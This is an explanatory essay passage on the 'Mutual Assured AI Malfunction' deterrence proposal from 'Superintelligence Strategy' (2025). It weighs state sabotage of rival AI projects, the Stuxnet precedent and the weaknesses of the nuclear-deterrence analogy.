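Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If a state tries to dominate the world through AI, they argue, its rivals will sabotage the attempt, so no state should expect to succeed. The rivals might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training of a model and, if that failed, attack power plants or data centres. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep a crisis under control, states would make clear in advance how they would escalate, and would build large data centres away from cities.

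Threatening a rival's data centre is attractive because it requires no trust, treaty or inspector's permission. The threat might also make a leading state readier to negotiate or to let others see what it is building. Covert sabotage has a partly encouraging precedent in the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. But Stuxnet only delayed Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

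The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, while a saboteur has to strike first, based on a guess about how close a rival's laboratory is to superintelligence. If the crucial advance is a better training method, satellites may not detect it. A state that waits for clear evidence may act too late, but if it acts on thin evidence, it may bomb a nuclear-armed country over an ordinary commercial model. Sabotage may not work for long either, because a developer can keep copies of its model in several places and move its training elsewhere.

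The threat of sabotage could also make AI less safe. A developer that expects sabotage has good reasons to hide its work, keep outside testers away and finish quickly. Protection against theft would also slow a saboteur. That is one reason a cautious government might welcome such protection, but it would make the threat less credible. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states be more open with each other about their AI projects to reduce these dangers. That would require some of the inspections and exchanges that the threat was supposed to make unnecessary.
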